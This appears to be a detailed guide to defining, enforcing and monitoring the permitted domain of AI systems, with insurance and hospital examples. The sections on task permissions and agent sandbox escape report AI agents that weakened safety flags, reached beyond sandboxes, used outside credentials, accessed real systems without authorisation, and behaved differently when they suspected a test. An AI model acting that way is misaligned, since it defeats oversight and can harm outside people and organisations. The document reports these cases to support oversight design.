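| Included claims | Theft, broken glass, burst pipes and storm damage to roofs, up to $5,000, with photographs and a repair quote |
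| Excluded claims | Flood, fire, injury and disputed ownership |
| Conditional claims | Burst pipes only with a plumber's report |
| Users | Trained claims staff in two named offices |
| Permissions | Read the claim and the policy, record a decision, and pay up to $5,000 per claim and $100,000 a day, with no access to email, the internet or other customers' files |
| Outside the domain | Stop, record the reason and pass the claim to a named team |
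| Expiry | 30 June, or earlier if the model or the policy wording changes |

The daily payment limit is needed because errors can repeat. With only the per-claim limit, 1,000 wrong payments could cost the insurer $5 million before anyone noticed.

The boundary should be clear enough that two people would classify the same claim the same way. The insurer can test this by having two members of staff separately mark 100 old claims as inside or outside it. If they disagree about ten, the wording is too vague for either staff or software to apply. The insurer should also send the agent some claims from outside the boundary to see whether it passes them on, much as ISO recommends testing vehicles outside their domain.

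### Permitting tasks instead of fields

An agent's success can vary greatly between tasks in the same field, such as software engineering, so permitting a whole field is simpler but less precise than permitting individual tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's own agents complete research tasks without human help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time when writing code that runs models for users. If the agents did equal numbers of both tasks, their average would be 52%. An owner who required an average of 70% would bar them from both tasks, even though they usually succeed at monitoring, and one who required 50% would permit both, even though they usually can't write the code without help.

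A list of permitted tasks may also need to limit how long the tasks are. In October 2026, coding agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the rates may not apply to the tasks they kept or to another company's work. The rates alone are also not enough to decide which tasks to permit. The owner still has to estimate, for each task, how much harm an error would do and how often checks would catch it. For example, an agent that writes serving code might be worth using if automatic tests catch its failures with little effort, while one missed fault in a training run could waste weeks of computing.

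One task often leads to another. An agent that monitors training runs may find a fault and try to fix the code, which is different work with a different failure rate. If the agent can read the logs but not change the code, it has to report the fault instead. The agent also needs to be kept from changing safeguards. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

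### Ways of enforcing the boundary

Building a limit into the product gives the most protection, because no one has to remember or agree to follow it. The insurer's payment software, for example, could reject any payment above $5,000. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a similar approach to a model with strong hacking skills. Some users receive only specific outputs, such as a software patch or a security alert, and have no direct access to the model, so a malicious user has less opportunity to steer it towards an attack.

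A built-in limit works only on what the product controls, and it can block sensible exceptions. It can also have flaws. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated environment it was working in) to read files outside it. The company rated the incident low severity.

When some requests fall within the permitted domain and others don't, the product can check each one as it arrives. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5.2. Automatic classifiers block high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research, and an older model answers those requests instead. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version, although Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust.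 If both claims are right, the previous version probably blocked many harmless requests.

Suppose the insurer's check stops 90% of flood claims and wrongly stops 2% of other claims. Among 1,000 claims, 50 of them from floods, it would stop 45 flood claims, miss the other five, and wrongly stop 19 other claims. At the review costs and error rates used earlier, sending the stopped claims to reviewers would save about $9,600, compared with $11,000 for a perfect check. An imperfect check can therefore be well worth using when a miss costs $2,000, but not when a miss could kill someone.

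The check also depends on what the input contains, so a flood claim may pass if the customer describes the flood as "water damage". A check that uses machine learning can fail in unfamiliar conditions too. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) leaves out neural-network detectors partly because each would need its own operational design domain.

Contract terms can cover things that software cannot detect, such as whether staff are trained or whether a customer uses the results for another purpose. ISO suggests that a city council could write an operational design domain into its specification when buying a driverless transport service. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes a standard that requires manufacturers to supply a defined domain and makes operators responsible for staying within it. The permitted domain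 can also depend on the customer, because a supplier can vet customers before giving them access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but organisations must apply for Mythos, which lacks some of Fable's safeguards.

A contract can usually be enforced only after someone has broken it and the other side has found out. The employee using the system may never have read the contract, and a payment from the operator to the supplier does not help an injured patient.

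Instructions to users are easy to write and can rely on users' judgement, for example by telling staff to take over when a customer seems confused. They fail when people are busy, have not read them or have a reason to ignore them. Ignoring them is sometimes lawful. In the US, doctors may generally use an authorised device outside its intended use if they judge that it will help a patient. That freedom can benefit patients who have no better option, but it means the intended use restricts the manufacturer more than the doctor.

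### How well agents keep to their permissions

An agent can also receive instructions, and developers have begun to measure whether it follows them when a technical limit fails. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside each sandbox that would help the model finish its task. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but then misbehaved far less often than earlier models.

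Pogorelec's article reports a narrower measure, which is how often a model used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The scenarios were deliberately tempting, so the 3.1% figure does not estimate how often the model breaks its limits in ordinary work. Mythos 5.2 also flagged that it might be in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

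O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, made models reach outside it up to 96% less often. If the initial rate were 25%, a 96% reduction would leave 1%, or 10 in every 1,000 equally tempting cases.

Agents have also exceeded their limits with real consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Mythos 5, with its usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

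In four other incidents, the description of the boundary was wrong. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the Claude models to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, which suggests that such incidents are rare, although its first, narrower search had missed one of the four. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general described as at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments.

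If breaching a limit would be serious, an owner should remove the access that makes the breach possible and treat the model's restraint as extra protection. Asking a user to approve each risky action can add further protection, depending on how carefully people read the requests.

### Observable conditions and hidden mechanisms

A system can also fail when it is used only within its permitted domain. The domain has to be defined by observable conditions, such as rain or a patient's age, but failures depend on mechanisms that those conditions only partly track.

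Suppose a developer excludes driving in rain because the vehicle brakes badly on slippery roads. In 1,000 hours of driving, the road is slippery for 100 hours. It rains for 80 hours, and the road is slippery in 70 of them. The rule is good because it removes 70% of the dangerous hours and only ten harmless ones. But 30 of the remaining 920 hours, or 3.3%, still have slippery roads, perhaps because the rain has just stopped or leaves have fallen.

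The developer can add wet surfaces and leaves to the list, but spilled oil may cause the next problem. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes listing every conceivable driving situation as impossible, and ASAM accepts that the list of attributes can never be complete. A restrictive default does not solve this, because it applies only to attributes that someone has thought to record. New situations inside the permitted domain also led to some of the software recalls by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company.

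A mechanism can change while every written condition stays the same. Suppose a severe storm damages thousands of roofs and local builders raise their prices. The insurer's agent learned repair prices from older claims, so it treats the new quotes as inflated and pays too little. The claims are still for storm damage, below $5,000 and complete with photographs. If the error rate is 20% on these claims and 0.5% on the rest, the overall rate exceeds the insurer's 1.67% review threshold once about 6% of permitted claims come from the storm area. The asthma rule has the same weakness, since "adults with asthma and pneumonia" describes the same patients before and after a hospital stops sending them to intensive care.

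*SecODD* (2026) examines similar failures in automated cyber defence, using scenarios instead of records from real systems. In one, the defence system wrongly isolates part of a network because it lacks information about a change. In another, maintenance takes conditions outside the declared domain, and the system locks out many users at once. The remedy in the second scenario is to remove the system's authority to revoke access across the whole organisation. Such a limit is useful because it applies whatever the cause of the error, but it has to match the harm. The insurer's daily limit, for example, would stop a run of overpayments but would not help customers who were paid too little.

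Another remedy is to choose the conditions by working backwards from the harm. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) does this for automated systems by tracing how a hazard could arise and selecting measurable conditions along the way. The insurer could trace underpayment to outdated prices, and outdated prices to a shortage of builders. It could then let the system handle roof claims only while recent quotes stay within 10% of the prices in the training data. This ties the permitted domain more closely to the causes of harm, but it relies on people to supply the causal reasoning and covers only the causes they think of.

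Tightening the existing conditions may not help. Halving the maximum claim to $2,500 would exclude many claims the agent handles well, and the agent would still underpay for smaller roof repairs. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* describes operational design domains as necessarily approximate and calls for monitors that detect when a system has left its domain. But a monitor that checked only the insurer's original conditions would have detected no problem after the storm.

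## Detecting that conditions have changed

To notice a change like the rise in repair prices after the storm, an owner has to compare current cases with the ones the system was built on. Some tests examine one input at a time and can stop a case before the system acts on it. Others check for gradual change across hundreds or thousands of cases that may each look ordinary.

### Scoring a single input

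Out-of-distribution detection automatically tests for inputs unlike those the system was built on. Most methods start from a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and use its internal values to score each new input. The owner sets a cut-off, often one that lets 95% of familiar inputs pass, and the system abstains on any input that fails it.

For each category k, a classifier calculates a number fₖ, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. It calculates the logits from the input's features, a list of numbers that summarises the input. Three scores are common:

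| Score | Calculation | Sign of an unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The highest probability, max pₖ | No category has a high probability |
| Distance from training data | Distance from the input's features to the nearest category average, adjusted for how much features normally vary | The features are far from every category |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(fₖ) | All the logits are low, so the energy is high |

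Confidence depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their size. If a classifier gives "cat" and "dog" logits of 10 and 5 for one photograph and 5 and 0 for another, its confidence is 99.3% both times. The energy is about −10 for the first photograph and −5 for the second, so the second looks less familiar.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such scores do not measure unfamiliarity. A classifier has low confidence when it cannot choose between its categories, so a photograph of a cat beside a dog may get a low score even if the training data contained many like it. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs also does not need to learn what distinguishes animals from aeroplanes, so it may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat. Distance scores have a similar flaw because they use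 only the features that helped to separate the original categories.

They tested 14 image classifiers on several unfamiliar datasets, with the cut-off set to pass 95% of familiar images. Confidence, energy and similar scores missed over 60% of the unfamiliar images on average. In another test, they used the distance score to detect images of dogs with a classifier that had learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The score's AUC was 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

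Larger models and more training data helped, but slowly. Training a classifier to give low confidence to examples of unfamiliar inputs improved detection on most of the tests, but made the classifier over 10% less accurate on familiar objects in altered images. A hospital that buys a new scanner may prefer a model that can read the new images to one that rejects them, so Li and colleagues advise owners to decide which behavior they want.

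Detection also has a theoretical limit. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that under several sets of conditions no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably. One difficulty is that the training data are the same whatever unfamiliar inputs come later. Suppose an insurer's training data contain only burst-pipe claims, many with photographs of wet carpets. If flood claims follow, their photographs may look the same, in which case a detector will either miss the flood claims or stop ordinary pipe claims too.

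Fang and colleagues add that some of their conditions may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) turns several of the negative results into positive ones by using a weaker standard, under which the amount of data needed may vary from problem to problem. This is of limited help to an owner, who does not know in advance how much data the problem will need. An owner should therefore test a detector on the changes that would do the most harm, and not assume that it will catch others.

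### How many alarms are right

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs lie outside the permitted domain, and a detector catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would raise 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Inside the domain | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
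| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 alarms, 95 are correct, or 16%. If 10% of the inputs lay outside the domain, the same detector would raise 1,400 alarms, and 950 of them, or 68%, would be correct. If the share of inputs outside the domain stayed at 1%, the owner would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to just under 1% to make half of the alarms correct.

The detection rates Li and colleagues measured would give a worse result. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs and misses over 60% of unfamiliar inputs would catch fewer than 40 of the 100 unfamiliar ones, so fewer than 8% of its alarms would be right.

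A detector can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. At the error rates used earlier, 20% for new claims and 0.5% for familiar ones, the insurer's system would be wrong on about 3.6% of the flagged claims. That is above the insurer's review threshold of 1.67%, so checking all 590 would still save money. This assumes that reviewers stay alert through five false alarms for every real one.

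### Selective prediction and conformal prediction

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. The owner chooses the threshold by comparing the share of past cases the system would answer with its error rate on them. For example, a system might make 15 errors if it answers 1,000 old claims, but four if it answers the 800 it is most confident about. Its error rate would fall from 1.5% to 0.5%, and people would have to decide the other 200. The method depends on confidence being lower where errors are more likely, which was not true of the Columbia River model when it was applied to new stations.

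Conformal prediction produces a range or set of answers with a guarantee about how often it will include the true one. Suppose the insurer's system estimates repair costs, and the insurer has 99 past claims that it did not use for training.

1. For each past claim, the insurer calculates the gap between the estimate and the true cost.
2. It sorts the gaps and finds the 90th smallest, which is, say, $400.
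3. For each new claim, it gives the estimate plus or minus $400.

If the new claim comes from the same source as the old ones, its gap is equally likely to take any place among the 100. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is one of the 90 smallest, and that the range includes the true cost. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general rule. For n past cases and an accepted miss rate α, the cut-off is gap number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

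P(the range includes the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces wide ranges. When a system chooses between categories, the method gives a set of possible answers, and the system can abstain if the set contains both "covered" and "not covered".

The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Independent cases from one unchanging source satisfy this, but a distribution shift usually breaks it. Suppose 80% of the past claims were for pipes and 20% for roofs, and the $400 range is wide enough for 95% of pipe claims and 70% of roof claims. Overall, it includes the true cost 90% of the time. If a windy winter reverses the mix, that falls to

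0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%

The reweighted version, from *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), restores the guarantee by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Each past pipe claim now counts as 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 of a claim, and each roof claim as 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 claims. Large gaps are more common among roof claims, so the cut-off rises above $400 until the range again includes the true cost at least 90% of the time.

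*KMM-CP* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind this correction. The relation between inputs and outcomes must stay the same. If builders raise their prices, the old gaps are out of date whatever their weights. Every kind of input in the new data must also have been possible in the old. If none of the past claims could have been a flood, weighting can't help with floods. The owner usually has to estimate the weights, and errors in them weaken the guarantee.

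### How well language models abstain

A language model can abstain by saying that it does not know, but whether it does so may depend on the wording of the prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to answer multiple-choice questions only if their confidence was above a stated threshold. The researchers tried 20 wordings of this instruction on one model, Gemma 3 27B. With the threshold at 100%, the model should almost never have answered, but only 13 of the wordings made it abstain more than 80% of the time.

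*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that have no definite answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog of unstated weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even though it made models better at answering questions.

Those models are now old, but *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports a similar weakness in newer ones. Six models received a picture and an instruction for a robot. They abstained in 41.3% of tasks where the object was missing, but in only 2.6% of tasks where the instruction could have meant more than one object. Models in the GPT 5.4 family abstained less when given more reasoning effort, possibly because they used it to find workarounds.

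Training may be part of the cause. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but often fail to say so. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) points to benchmarks that reward lucky guesses and give no credit for admitting ignorance. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) shows that a model can learn to abstain more, but the model in that experiment also said "I don't know" to answerable questions beyond its ability. An owner who wants people to handle the hard cases may welcome that behavior.

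Current models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. This puts its hallucination rate above 50%.

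A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. The test also covers only factual knowledge, so a model that admits it does not know a date may still decide a flood claim that it should have left to a person.

### Testing the stream for drift

Drift tests compare a recent batch of cases with a reference batch, often from the training data. An owner can run them on inputs, outputs or outcomes:

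| Data tested | Example in a hospital | Available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Patients' ages and blood tests | At once | A change may be harmless |
| Outputs | Share of patients rated high-risk | At once | Opposite changes can cancel out |
| Outcomes | Deaths compared with the number predicted | Days to years later | Harm may occur before the test detects it |

A common test for inputs is the population stability index, or PSI. It divides a variable into groups and compares each group's share of the old and new cases:

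PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Many companies investigate when the population stability index (PSI) exceeds 0.2. If roof claims double from 20% to 40% of an insurer's claims, the PSI is 0.196, just below that threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, another common choice, compares the shares of old and new cases that fall below each value and finds the largest difference.

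A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can detect a small change that persists. Suppose a system handles 100 claims a day and normally refuses ten. Thirteen refusals in one day would be unremarkable. The chart keeps a running total, adding each day's refusals minus 11 but never letting the total fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches ten. If refusals rise to an average of 13 a day, the total grows by about two a day and usually triggers an alarm within a week or so. A higher alarm level would give fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real change.

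False alarms are a problem here too. If an owner tests 20 unrelated inputs every day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one each day. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed. The PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, but on an average of only 1.6 days with 200 cases a day, because small samples vary more by chance. With ten groups and 50 cases, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18.

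The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised false alarms on less than one day in 30. When Singh added a large change in people's ages, the test detected it on up to 90% of days. The MMD test also raised few false alarms, but it missed almost every real change at its default settings. An owner should therefore add an artificial change to past data to check that a test that raises few alarms can detect anything. A clinic with 50 patients a day could also combine four days of data before using the PSI, though the warning would come later.

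Real data also vary with the seasons, which can cause false alarms. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) lists separating genuine shifts from seasonality and noise as an unsolved problem. Comparing this January with last January, instead of with December, would remove some of these false alarms.

### Changes that only outcomes reveal

Tests on a model's inputs and outputs cannot detect a pure concept shift, in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changes but the inputs do not. A fixed model gives the same output for the same input, so if the mix of inputs stays the same, the mix of outputs does too. To illustrate with the asthma rule, suppose a hospital treats 100 asthmatic patients with pneumonia before it starts sending such patients home, and 100 similar patients afterwards. The death rates are the same invented ones used earlier.

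| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Asthmatic patients | 100 | 100 |
| Average predicted risk | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Expected deaths | About 9 | 25 |

Only the last row changes, and detecting that change also requires enough cases. At a hospital with ten such patients a month, average deaths would rise from 0.9 a month to 2.5, but three or more deaths would occur by chance in about 5% of months even under the old care. The hospital might need several months of data to be sure.

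A concept shift is easier to catch if its cause shows up in the data, as the storm did in the insurer's repair quotes. In the asthma case, the hospital could record where it treats each patient and raise an alarm when the pattern changes.

Owners can sometimes get an early substitute for the outcome. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, suggests comparing an AI system's output with the radiologist's final report. The comparison is less useful if the radiologist relied on the system. For systems that report X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists check a random selection of the X-rays the system has called normal.

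Monitoring only a model's outputs can miss a change in conditions. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a risk score that estimates each veteran's chance of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the score for more than five million veterans a year and compared it with what happened. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, but the actual rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, so a test on the average output would not have detected the change.

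Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, a relative fall of 22%, which meant about 18,300 more false alarms. The overall outcome rate fell by a similar 21%. The score was not much worse at identifying the veterans affected, catching about 48% of them in both years. Tests on the inputs would have detected a change, because 19 variables had shifted, but removing those variables and retraining did not reduce the drift.

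### Monitoring in live use

The Mayo Clinic's radiology department runs 17 of its own algorithms more than 10,000 times a week. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how staff monitor them with daily alerts, weekly charts and annual reviews. The most useful signal was often a count of each algorithm's runs. For two algorithms, the weekly count fell to zero. In one case, someone had changed the label on a type of scan, so the scans no longer reached the algorithm. In the other, a change to the computer system had disconnected the algorithm, and the department retired it because another model could do the work.

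A third algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, began to crash more often. Each failure looked different until staff analysed a year of them together and traced most to large images and thin slices from new scanners. The department stopped sending these images to the algorithm and began work on a new model. Without the algorithm, specialists took a median of 44 minutes per case instead of 19. Cook and colleagues mostly describe failures that left no output, which are easier to notice than wrong answers.

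Outcome data can reveal the wrong answers a system gives when conditions change. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) recorded every use of several hospital AI systems and linked many of the records to later outcomes. One system, at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, predicts which patients will miss an appointment. Over eight months, it made 2.9 million predictions with an AUC of 0.646. In severe weather, patients missed more appointments and the AUC fell by up to 0.084.

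An overall average can hide a large error in a small group. In the same records, the system predicted that 31.7% of patients with evening appointments would miss them, but 58.5% did. Those appointments made up only 0.07% of the total, so the error moved the overall average by about 0.02 percentage points. Noori and colleagues found the error by checking different times of day separately. Checking groups separately can also raise false alarms. At a hospital in Bern, a CUSUM chart briefly crossed its warning line for a gap in accuracy between men and women, probably because some groups were small.

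The Bern system, which warns of organ failure in intensive care, also had a more dangerous fault, which was that its risk scores fell as a patient's latest blood test got older. Among patients whose circulation would fail within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the latest test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The system had apparently learned to associate recent tests with higher risk, because doctors order tests when they are worried. A doctor could mistake the falling score for an improvement in the patient. The developers had checked for this problem before deployment and found only a small effect, but they had left out the cases with missing measurements, where the effect was largest.

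### What should follow an alarm

An owner should decide in advance who will respond to an alarm and what will happen to cases in the meantime. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning, which starts an investigation, and for a stop, which suspends the system if safety is at risk. Suppose an AI system clears 1,000 X-rays a week as normal and radiologists recheck a random 50. The hospital might investigate if they find two errors and stop the system if they find four. At a normal error rate of 0.5%, the hospital would get a false warning about one week in 40 and almost never a false stop. If the error rate rose to 5%, it would get at least a warning in 72% of weeks but stop the system in only 24%. To stop the system sooner, the hospital would need to recheck a larger sample.

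A fallback, which may be a person, a simple rule or an older version of the system, handles the cases while the owner looks for the cause. *CausalNav* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a controller that stops using a learned planner and returns to a basic controller when the planner is unlikely to be reliable. In a simulated pendulum task, it fell back in all ten runs, which was the right choice because forcing it to use the planner in earlier trials had lowered its score. However, the fallback followed a fixed rule based on the number of possible actions, so the result does not show that the controller could detect a change. A human fallback needs enough staff. If a system decides 1,000 claims a day and staff can handle 50, stopping the system creates a backlog of 950 claims on the first day.

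The right longer-term response depends on the cause:

| Cause | Typical sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Data no longer reach the system properly | Run counts fall or values are missing | Repair the connection |
| A new kind of input | Failures cluster in one group | Exclude that group until a new test |
| A different outcome rate | Predictions are too high or too low, but the ranking holds | Correct the estimates |
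| A changed relation | Similar cases have different outcomes from before | Stop the affected use and retrain on new outcomes |
| People acting on the system's output | Outcomes change after deployment | Change how people use the output |

Narrowing a system's scope is often less disruptive than stopping it entirely. The Mayo Clinic excluded images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and the algorithm kept working on the rest. In Bern, 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside, so the hospital stopped sending them those alarms.

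Retraining can work well when the new data reflect lasting conditions. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* covers 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Statistical tests that did not need outcome data detected shifts in patients, admissions and laboratory tests. Retraining the model when they detected a shift significantly improved its performance during the Covid-19 pandemic.

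Retraining does not help when the system causes the change. If the pneumonia hospital retrained its model after sending asthmatics home, 25% of them would have died in the new data, so the model would rate them as high-risk. The hospital would return them to intensive care, their death rate would fall to 8%, and the next retrained model would rate them as low-risk again. *High Time for Pathology AI* therefore treats retraining as an option only after staff have found the root cause. If they cannot find it and an error could do serious harm, the owner should shut the system down, as hospitals have done with some models.

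## Designing the human check

Tests on a system's inputs and outputs can miss a change in what causes what, and outcomes may take months to arrive. Someone who knows the work may notice sooner. In a human causal check, that person asks whether the reasons behind an output still hold in the case at hand, and has the power to stop the output if they do not. The reviewer should ask:

1. Why would this input lead to this outcome?
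2. Has that reason changed here?
3. What will the action itself alter?
4. What do I know that the system was not given?

### A roof claim after a storm

In the hypothetical insurance case, the agent learned repair prices before a storm raised them. A customer sends photographs of a damaged roof and a builder's quote for $4,800, and the agent proposes to pay $3,400.

The reviewer first works out why a high quote would lead to a lower payment. In past claims, a quote far above the usual price generally meant the builder had inflated it, so the agent learned to pay the usual price.

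To check whether that reason still holds, the reviewer looks up five other quotes from the same town since the storm. They are about 40% above last year's prices, which would put a $3,400 repair at $4,760. Builders are scarce, so a high quote no longer suggests that someone has inflated it.

The reviewer next considers what the payment would do. With only $3,400, the customer might not be able to hire anyone, and rain would then damage the rooms below. The insurer's records would also show that it settled the claim for $3,400, so a model retrained on them would learn that this was the right price.

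Finally, the reviewer knows about the storm, but the agent doesn't because it can read only the claim and the policy. The reviewer pays the $4,800 and reports the problem so that the insurer can hold other roof claims from the area. The report may matter more than the payment, since the same error could affect hundreds of customers.

The check must also be able to confirm the agent's answer. If the other five quotes had been close to last year's prices, the storm would have been no reason to pay more. People can usually think of a plausible story for either decision, so the insurer should ask reviewers to support an override with a fact a colleague could look up.

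### Which outputs to review

If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and each takes two minutes to review, the reviews take about 33 hours. That would occupy more than four reviewers, each working eight hours without a break. Two minutes would also be too short for the roof claim. If every check took half an hour, the insurer would need more than 62 reviewers.

The table compares four arrangements. It assumes two minutes to check an output, ten minutes to decide a case from scratch, and a detector that flags 59 cases in 1,000, as in the earlier false-alarm example.

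| Arrangement | Reviewer time per 1,000 decisions | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every output | 33 hours | A reviewer can stop any error before it does harm | Reviewers hurry and may agree by habit |
| Review only flagged cases | 2 hours | Time goes to the doubtful cases | Reviewers never see the errors that the detector misses |
| Audit a random 50 | Under 2 hours | It can reveal errors that nobody expected | It often comes too late for the customer concerned |
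| Decide every case before seeing the output | 167 hours | The output cannot influence the first judgement | It saves no work |

Requiring a person to approve every output invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, a system that rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see the rating and then confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures do not prove that the officials are careless, because the 3.2% covers all ratings and a prisoner with an 18% chance of reoffending may still be a higher risk than most. But we cannot tell from the agreement rate alone whether officials are checking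 the ratings carefully or confirming them by default.

A daily random audit takes little time, but it may need several days to find uncommon errors. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one error. Sampling 50 decisions each day for five days raises the chance to about 92%.

Agudo and colleagues also tested whether people judge better if they decide before seeing the AI's advice. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness statements, with advice from a supposed AI system that was wrong about the last one. Among people who judged that defendant before seeing the advice, 66% gave the rating that the statements supported, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. Once the first group saw the advice and could revise their answers, their accuracy fell to 43%, compared with 34% for people who saw the advice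 from the start, a difference that could be due to chance.

Seeing the advice first helped when it was correct. Of those who saw it first, 63% were right about both of the other defendants, compared with 35% of those who judged alone. The participants were not legal professionals, and real cases are rarely so simple. Even so, the results suggest that an owner who wants an independent judgement should record it before showing the output. If the judgement and the output differ, a second person could settle the case, though Agudo and colleagues did not test this.

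Owners can also combine the arrangements. Suppose reviewers decide first on only the 59 flagged cases and a random 50 of the rest. At ten minutes each, these 109 cases take about 18 hours, roughly half the time needed to approve all 1,000 outputs at two minutes each. Reviewers also spend more time on each case they see.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively:

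- **Causal power:** The reviewer can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does a right to object if managers ignore objections.
- **Epistemic access:** The reviewer knows enough to recognise a risk and choose a response. This does not require perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control:** The reviewer can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, as can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
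- **Fitting intentions:** The reviewer wants to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who must also check for unfairness may have conflicting aims, if correcting it means interviewing candidates who look weaker.

For the roof claim, the insurer would have to let the reviewer hold the payment, show recent local quotes beside the agent's figure and allow enough time to compare them. A bonus for keeping payouts low would give the reviewer the wrong intentions. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report whenever they overrule a system may let doubtful outputs pass. The insurer could instead ask for a one-line reason whether the reviewer accepts the agent's figure or overrules it.

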